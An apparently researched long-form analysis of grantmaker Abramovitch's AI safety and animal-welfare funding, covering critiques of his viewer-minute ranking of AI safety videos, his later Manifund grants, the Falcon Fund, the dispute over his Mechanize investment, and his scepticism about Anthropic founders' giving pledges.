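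Cognitive Revolution's score shows a problem with the formula. The channel cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so the ranking counted only $250,000 as its cost. Using the full cost would cut its score by two-thirds, and if the channel had broken even, its score would have been infinite. Abramovitch acknowledged that revenue "somewhat breaks" his formulas. It is good for a channel to support itself, but such a channel may have little need for donations.

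Some of these errors were avoidable. Trazzi had warned Abramovitch that the draft missed important data and offered to help if he delayed publication. Chen explained that he and Abramovitch were together putting in about a quarter of one full-time job, and said he preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. The corrections arrived within days, but by then donors could already see a ranking that placed Trazzi's account among the worst buys.

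### Whether a minute is the right unit

Jeff Kaufman, a Forum commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video. The formula scores the long video higher, at 240 million minutes against 200 million. Kaufman expected the value of each extra minute to fall, since a good video makes its most important points first. He concluded that the ranking could not show that short videos are worse, because that result followed almost directly from the choice of metric.

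Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's example but would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. This implies that an hour-long viewer is worth about 17 to 25 two-minute viewers, compared with 30 under the formula. So he agreed that the value per minute falls with longer viewing, but not by enough to worry about. He asked whether anyone had ever taken action because of a video under a minute long. Another commenter answered that almost nobody acts on any single video, but that a short one can lead the platform to recommend more on the subject.

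As evidence, Spartz said that short-form views earn 10 to 100 times less from advertising than long-form ones. A long-form view might last 20 or 30 times as long, so these rates are roughly consistent with paying by the minute. However, they reflect what a viewer is worth to an advertiser, and Spartz makes long videos himself.

Dickens thought the hundredth minute of viewing matters far less than the first. He recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok went from last to first, with six times the score of the next channel. When he combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme values, the TikTok came fifth. AI in Context and AI Species finished in the top three every time. Their position is the most reliable part of the ranking, though Dickens's lists contain the same data errors.

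### Young channels

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, objected that the method compares one project's first year with another's first ten. He said it would have ranked the chipmaker Nvidia poorly at the same stage. Abramovitch replied that every creator would argue that their own channel was about to grow, so measuring past results was fairest. The post does advise funders to consider growth separately. Dickens sided with Shapira, reasoning that most of Doom Debates' value lies in the chance that it becomes very popular. The show still came last in all his recalculations.

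AI in Context's score was based on a single hit video. Dickens suggested shrinking the estimates for channels with few videos towards the average, and Chana Messinger, who works on AI in Context, also expected its later videos to do worse. Its next video cost slightly more and had about 30% as much watch time by the end of 2025, although it had been out for three months less.

### Whether watching leads to anything

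One commenter, lilly, pointed out that a year of healthy life is valuable in itself, while a minute of viewing matters only if it leads to something else. She compared the QAVM to the number of bed nets distributed rather than the number of malaria cases averted. Another commenter, Lucia, proposed tracing how money leads to views, then to changes in beliefs and behaviour, using data such as shares, clicks on career resources and offers of help.

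Abramovitch answered neither of them directly, but he had told Kaufman that donors are really trying to buy engagement, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He regarded viewer-minutes as an imperfect proxy for these. But a minute of viewing may lead to more action on some channels than on others, and the ranking's only data on this are his own ratings and a few anecdotes.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, has tried to measure persuasion by surveying people to find the share who change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video. Its founder reported a lasting change in 22% of people on average, and about 1.8 million people persuaded in total. He also estimated 254 minutes of attention per dollar, in the range of the better YouTube channels. The number of people persuaded is closer to what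 donors want than minutes of attention. But the 1.8 million depends mostly on newspaper circulation figures, which he conceded may be too high, and people taking a survey probably pay more attention than people leafing through a newspaper.

### The quality ratings

Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok account an overall quality of 0.1 and his podcast 0.2, compared with 12 for Miles. Trazzi found the 60-fold gap between the podcast and Miles hard to believe, since the podcast's second most popular video was an interview with Miles. Cognitive Revolution, which was rated 12 times higher than the podcast, had also reposted one of Trazzi's interviews. Abramovitch replied that short-form audiences are much worse and that clips of other people's podcasts don't convey a message well. This is a reasonable argument against the TikTok account, but it hardly applies to the podcast.

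Trazzi's own ratings were 2.7 for the podcast and 1.0 for TikTok. He first rated TikTok 2.0, using a fidelity of 0.9, but Neel Nanda objected that most people on the app are idly scrolling. Trazzi agreed and halved the fidelity. Nanda thought Abramovitch's 0.1 might be fair for TikTok, but that 0.2 for the podcast was unreasonable because many of its viewers probably already cared about AI safety. With the corrected minutes, TikTok delivers 16 QAVM per dollar on Abramovitch's rating, which is worse than a Super Bowl advertisement, and 160 on Trazzi's, which is in the range of a good channel.

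Miles's rating of 12 came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and said everyone named Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was the earliest such YouTuber and so the obvious name to give. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he granted that this biased the sample towards the city and its AI safety scene. The rating is supposed to measure Miles's average viewer, and the survey is weak evidence about that, though it is decent evidence that he has reached people who end up in that scene.

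### What the next dollar buys

Abramovitch and Austin measured the average results of past spending, but they concede that a donor should probably look at what additional money would achieve, which can be very different. For example, a channel might have produced 60 million viewer-minutes at a net cost of $250,000, an average of 240 per dollar. If a new gift of $50,000 paid for better cameras and added 2 million minutes, it would buy only 40 per dollar. If the channel would have bought the cameras anyway with sponsorship income, the gift would add no minutes. The ranking also leaves out channels that failed, so a donor can't use it to estimate the return on funding new creators in general.

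The ranking supports some modest conclusions. Successful channels can hold people's attention for much less money than advertising can. A high budget per video doesn't have to mean poor value, since AI in Context spent over $100,000 on one video and still scored well. A channel as expensive as Rational Animations needs some justification beyond the number of minutes watched, such as an unusually good audience. The exact order means little, because a correction or a different rating can change a score tenfold. Abramovitch said the ranking shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

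### Trazzi's alternative and the missing sequel

A few days later, Trazzi published *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). He kept the three quality ratings but argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong proxy if the goal is to get viewers to act. His main example was Siliconversations, a YouTube channel missing from the ranking. One of its videos urged viewers to email their representatives and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believed it led to far fewer emails.

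Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the quality ratings and by the number of successful calls to action per view. He then added factors for originality and for how neglected the type of content is. The call-to-action factor is an improvement because it uses observable behaviour, but it gives a score of zero to a video without a call to action and counts an email the same as a career change. Trazzi recognized that this could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He therefore preferred to compare channels of the same kind, such as podcasts with podcasts. His formula is not obviously self-serving, because his most popular clips had no calls to action and reused other people's material.

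Abramovitch planned to extend the ranking to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare research, policy work and training programmes such as MATS, which prepares people for AI safety research. He added a short film, *Writing Doom*, to the unadjusted list later that September. But as of November 2026, neither the post nor his Manifund page shows any sign of the larger comparison. The hard part of building a GiveWell for AI safety, finding one unit to measure both videos and research papers, therefore remains undone.

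Abramovitch helped fund an attempt to improve the unit for videos. An economics student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 to hold eight watch parties of ten people each and have the content scored by trained raters and experts. The Manifund proposal was to use the results to check whether YouTube statistics predict understanding and later curiosity. This could have replaced some of Abramovitch's guesses with data, although people paid $40 an hour to watch in a group may not behave like ordinary viewers. Abramovitch gave $5,000 of the $6,060 that the student's Manifund account shows for the project. By January 2026, the student had moved on to research on technical AI governance, and there are no known published results.

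## Later grants, the Falcon Fund and the dispute over Mechanize, 2025 to 2026

Manifund gave Abramovitch a second budget of $100,000 in 2025. By mid-2026, he had made eight grants totaling $99,110, including the $5,000 for watch parties. The table lists the other seven and what he cited in their favour.

| Grant | Amount | What he cited |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna Patel, isolating dangerous knowledge in models | $24,110 | A 45-minute call and an earlier talk with her mentor |
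| CaML, making AI value animals | $20,000 | The importance of the goal |
| YouTube channel on progress studies | $20,000 | The recipient's scripts for an AI safety channel |
| Research on AI scams aimed at older people | $10,000 | A one-hour call and the scale of the harm |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $7,500 | A 90-minute call and other people's opinions |
| Videos on free speech in the UK | $7,500 | A two-hour call and the recipient's writing |
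| *Making God*, a documentary on AI risk | $5,000 | The neglect of mass communication about AI |

None of the write-ups estimates a cost per result. Abramovitch published the QAVM ranking during this period, but he still chose grants much as he had in 2023, relying on calls, endorsements and his own sense of what mattered. The scam research fits his old preference for direct work with quick feedback. The YouTube grant is odder, because it drew a scriptwriter away from a successful AI safety channel. Abramovitch listed that as a reservation but thought people should generally work on what they want.

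### Tarbell and the proposed research fund

Abramovitch wanted much more press coverage of AI, and he thought Tarbell, which supports reporters on the subject, had done the most and the best work so far. A couple of people had told him they liked its reporters. He also thought it was a great sign that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, whom he had backed in 2023, had given Tarbell a grant.

Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly, and Abramovitch worried that it had not been very cost-effective in doing so, though he admitted he hadn't done many calculations. Tarbell would have been a natural subject for such calculations, since he planned to extend the video ranking to articles.

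He also disliked it when groups tried very hard to raise money outside Open Philanthropy or ran matching campaigns, in which a large donor promises to add a dollar for each dollar that others give. He called both a sort of tragedy of the commons, presumably because each group gains by drawing donors away from the others while the total given hardly grows. This is a good objection to matching if the large donor would have given the money anyway, but it is weaker against looking for other donors, particularly for a journalism group, whose reporters will find it harder to look independent if one foundation with strong views on AI pays for everything.

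He was more sceptical of the AI Safety Research Fund, a proposed new funder. He had already given his opinion privately, and in public he asked which gaps it would fill that existing funders did not cover, what important or urgent work was going unfunded, and which of its donors would give to AI safety but weren't already doing so. He was applying the criteria of room for more funding and counterfactual impact to a funder instead of a charity, and a new fund adds little if it moves the same donors' money to the same projects.

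### Krishna Patel and CaML

Patel is trying to confine a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to one part of the model. If that works, developers could disable that part and leave the model's other abilities intact. Abramovitch was impressed by how clearly she explained the project, her measures of success and her reasons for working outside a major AI company. He gave what he had left and hoped she would reach the full $150,000. He expected the grant to resemble the one to Joseph Bloom.

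Abramovitch had no major reservations, which is surprising. Much of the knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon is also ordinary biology, so it may be hard to separate from the rest. In 2023 he had told readers when he couldn't judge the science behind a grant. This time the quality of the explanation seems to have been enough to satisfy him.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) works on getting AI systems to care about animals. Abramovitch found it hard to imagine a good future in which AI does not value all sentient life, and called the project "a great first crack at the problem". He disclosed that he was on CaML's board and had helped write the proposal, which he then approved with other people's money. Readers can discount his opinion because of this disclosure, but he did not give them an outside opinion of the project.

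### The Falcon Fund

On 24 April 2026, Abramovitch and Austin Chen announced the Falcon Fund on the EA Forum. Abramovitch runs the animal welfare fund without a salary, and it has a particular interest in how advanced AI could affect animals. It promises decisions within a week on grants of $25,000 to $150,000. The announcement calls the fund a bet on his "taste and execution" and cites his 2023 AI safety grants as evidence that he can spot talent.

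The fund aimed to raise $2 million by 15 May. Chen later reopened the appeal with a lower minimum. The first grant Abramovitch wrote up on the fund's Manifund page was for $20,000, less than the advertised range. It paid for texts in which AI systems treat animals well and explain why. AI companies could use them in mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning. Abramovitch thought a large effect was unlikely at this scale and that later training might erase it, but he knew of no other grantmaker who would pay for the work. He had asked the AI Safety Research Fund to name gaps of this kind.

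He wrote "N/A" under conflicts of interest. Jasmine Brazilek then commented that CaML was also part of the effort. Abramovitch may not have known this, and CaML may have received none of the money. But if he was still on CaML's board, he should have said so in the write-up.

### The objection to Mechanize

After listing its AI safety grants, the announcement claimed that Abramovitch had "nudged" his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the company its first investment. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett came from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They launched Mechanize in 2025 to enable "the full automation of the economy", according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. The statement names Abramovitch, Patrick Collison and Jeff Dean among the investors.

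Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI models. A model attempts a task there, such as repairing a program, and receives a score. Training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Some critics of the company's launch feared it would speed up the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the launch as a move towards specialised AI, but Richard Ngo replied that this was one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch.

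Michael Dickens, who favours slowing AI down, objected to the Mechanize item in the Falcon Fund announcement. He wrote that Mechanize aims to replace human labour and denies that misalignment is a concern, and that it should not count in favour of anyone's AI safety record. Abramovitch answered that he had not really nudged Erdil, who was already starting the company, and that he had invested because he expected a good return, which he got. He said Mechanize had no trouble raising money, so his investment replaced part of someone else's. He also said he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in the previous five months and would have given less without the investment. He added that he would have left the item out, but Chen had really wanted it in.

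Chen took responsibility for any errors and said the main nudge had been to persuade the founders that a non-profit was the wrong structure for their plans. He considered Mechanize good or at least neutral. He thought most companies benefit the world and liked it when people who shared his values got rich, because they often donate. He also said that Mechanize mostly sold coding environments to Anthropic, whose progress he leaned towards supporting.

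These replies largely concede the point about classification. Mechanize may be evidence that Abramovitch can spot good founders and investments, which matters for running a fund. It is evidence of good judgement about AI safety only if the company makes AI safer, and Chen mostly argues that it has other benefits.

### The replacement argument

Suppose a company wants $5 million and investors offer it $6 million. If one of them puts in $100,000, others put in $100,000 less, and the company ends up with the same amount. The investment mainly affects who gets the profits. If Abramovitch gives more of his profits to help animals than the person he displaced would have, the investment looks good even to someone who dislikes the company.

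This is a strong argument about the money, given the other backers. It is less certain if his offer was in fact the first, because an early commitment can make it easier to get others. The displaced investor may also have put the money into another AI company. The argument doesn't cover his advice, which could have mattered much more than his money if he helped persuade the founders to set up a company instead of a non-profit.

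If Mechanize would have raised the same money without him, he deserves neither blame nor credit for helping create it, and can be praised only for his foresight.

Abramovitch and Austin also posted the announcement on LessWrong, where Abramovitch added that all of Mechanize's revenue came from AI companies, so anyone who accepts investing in those companies should accept investing in Mechanize. One commenter replied that he did not endorse investing in AI companies in order to donate later, and had turned down chances to do so. Abramovitch's argument therefore does not apply to people who object to both investments. Someone could also accept investing in an AI company that does safety research but object to investing in a supplier that only makes models more capable.

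The replacement argument is harder to apply to Abramovitch's job at Mechanize. In later Forum comments, he called his work there "very important for (classical) AI safety" but said he couldn't say much about it. If the work is that important, it presumably matters that he is the one doing it. He has not publicly explained how the work makes AI safer, so outsiders can't evaluate his claim.

### His odds on AGI and doom

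In January 2026, Colbourn (2026) argued in *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline* that a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that year made a global pause urgent. Abramovitch replied that he put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%. Combined with his 10% ceiling on the chance of doom given AGI, this implies at most a 1% chance of doom from AGI arriving that year. When another commenter suggested that people hold such views to stay sane, Abramovitch said he relied on base rates, current systems and current progress. He described his timelines as roughly medium, though many readers might call them long.

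Mowshowitz identifies timing as a central disagreement about Mechanize. Its founders did not expect superintelligence until about 2045. If they are right, automating ordinary work may bring many benefits well before the most dangerous systems exist, but if superintelligence is close, it leaves less time to make superintelligence safe. Judging by his odds, Abramovitch is closer to the founders than to Colbourn, which makes his choice of employer easier to understand.

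Even if extinction is unlikely, small changes in its probability matter, because with 8 billion people alive, raising it by a hundredth of a percentage point would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation. The dispute therefore depends on how much Mechanize changes the risk, and in which direction, which his two numbers don't measure. They also fit awkwardly with the Falcon Fund's appeal, which gives timelines for transformative AI as one reason for its speed. Medium timelines could still justify moving quickly, since the fund focuses on the next ten years, but they make a week's delay less harmful.

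### Conflicts of interest

Abramovitch has said that he does not consider the Falcon Fund's grants to be related to classical AI safety, and that AI safety people should not make decisions for other causes. This is a reasonable answer to a donor who only wants to help animals. But the fund is not completely separate from AI safety, because it pays for work on the values of AI models and has cited his AI safety record in its favor.

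The more general worry is about incentives. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a Forum post, discusses what happens when the staff of an AI company become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. Abramovitch's position is similar on a much smaller scale, because he earns money from a company that AI developers pay and also judges groups that want to restrain those developers. Manifund's form has a question about a grantmaker's ties to the recipient, so it would not normally reveal an interest of this kind.

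In a 2025 discussion of an activist's attack on Barnett, Abramovitch said PauseAI was outside the mainstream of effective altruism and called its activism very inflammatory. Many people with no stake in Mechanize would agree, and he was discussing the group's standing and tone, not its results. Still, he was an investor in Mechanize siding with one of its founders against a critic. There is no clear evidence that the investment changed his opinion, and his low estimate of the risk of AI doom would lead him to a similar view anyway. He has also recently judged the founders of Anthropic most harshly, and Chen describes Anthropic as Mechanize's main customer.

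### Anthropic's founders as donors

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately*, urged people to start organizations that could use an expected $50 billion a year, much of it from Anthropic's founders and staff. Abramovitch doubted that so much money would come. He said the founders had not mentioned philanthropy for over three years, as far as he knew, and that people who promise to give away large sums very rarely follow through. He also thought it was hard for an organization that has no money yet to become able to use a lot of it well.

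Nick Laing showed that the claim about silence was wrong by pointing to a recent interview in which Daniela Amodei discussed the pledge by all seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Abramovitch called this typical PR and said he would remain sceptical even if they had put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. He knew of no legal mechanism that bound them. He trusted many of the employees much more, partly because some had binding agreements to donate stock.

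His description of the founders as distancing themselves from effective altruism has some support. In a comment on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, an Anthropic employee wished the company were less evasive about the subject. But Abramovitch gave no figures for his base rate, and the founders may not be typical billionaires. Lorenzo Buonanno cited a 2010 GiveWell post about Dario Amodei's donations, including $10,000 to GiveWell, probably well over 10% of a graduate student's income. He also noted that Daniela Amodei is active on GiveWell's board, and Abramovitch changed his view slightly in response.

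Buonanno had asked for a bet on whether the founders would together donate more than $1 billion before 2030. Abramovitch offered even odds that Dario Amodei alone would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Amodei would have to transfer the money, and any US public charity would count. Buonanno did not take the bet, noting that other founders might give or that they might wait until after 2027. The terms favour Abramovitch, since a donor who intends to keep the pledge could easily miss a deadline one year away. A transfer to a donor-advised fund may also count under the terms, though Abramovitch had said that such a transfer would not convince him.

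Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) estimated each founder's pledge at about $5.4 billion and the seven founders' combined pledges at $37.8 billion. The estimate assumed that each founder held 1.8% of the company and that Anthropic went public at its February valuation of $380 billion.

At that valuation, a gift of $1 billion would be about 15% of Dario Amodei's stake. A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, though insiders often have to wait months to sell theirs. A listing does not make a pledge binding, so Abramovitch's main objection still applies.

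If the founders gave 10% of that $37.8 billion to AI safety in one year, the field would receive about $3.8 billion, at least three times what Coefficient Giving expected to give it in 2026. Many groups would then have no room for more funding at their present size, so a small donor's grant to them would achieve little. Charities had seen no sign of such money by June. John Salter had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global wellbeing groups, and none had mentioned new interest from Anthropic's staff.
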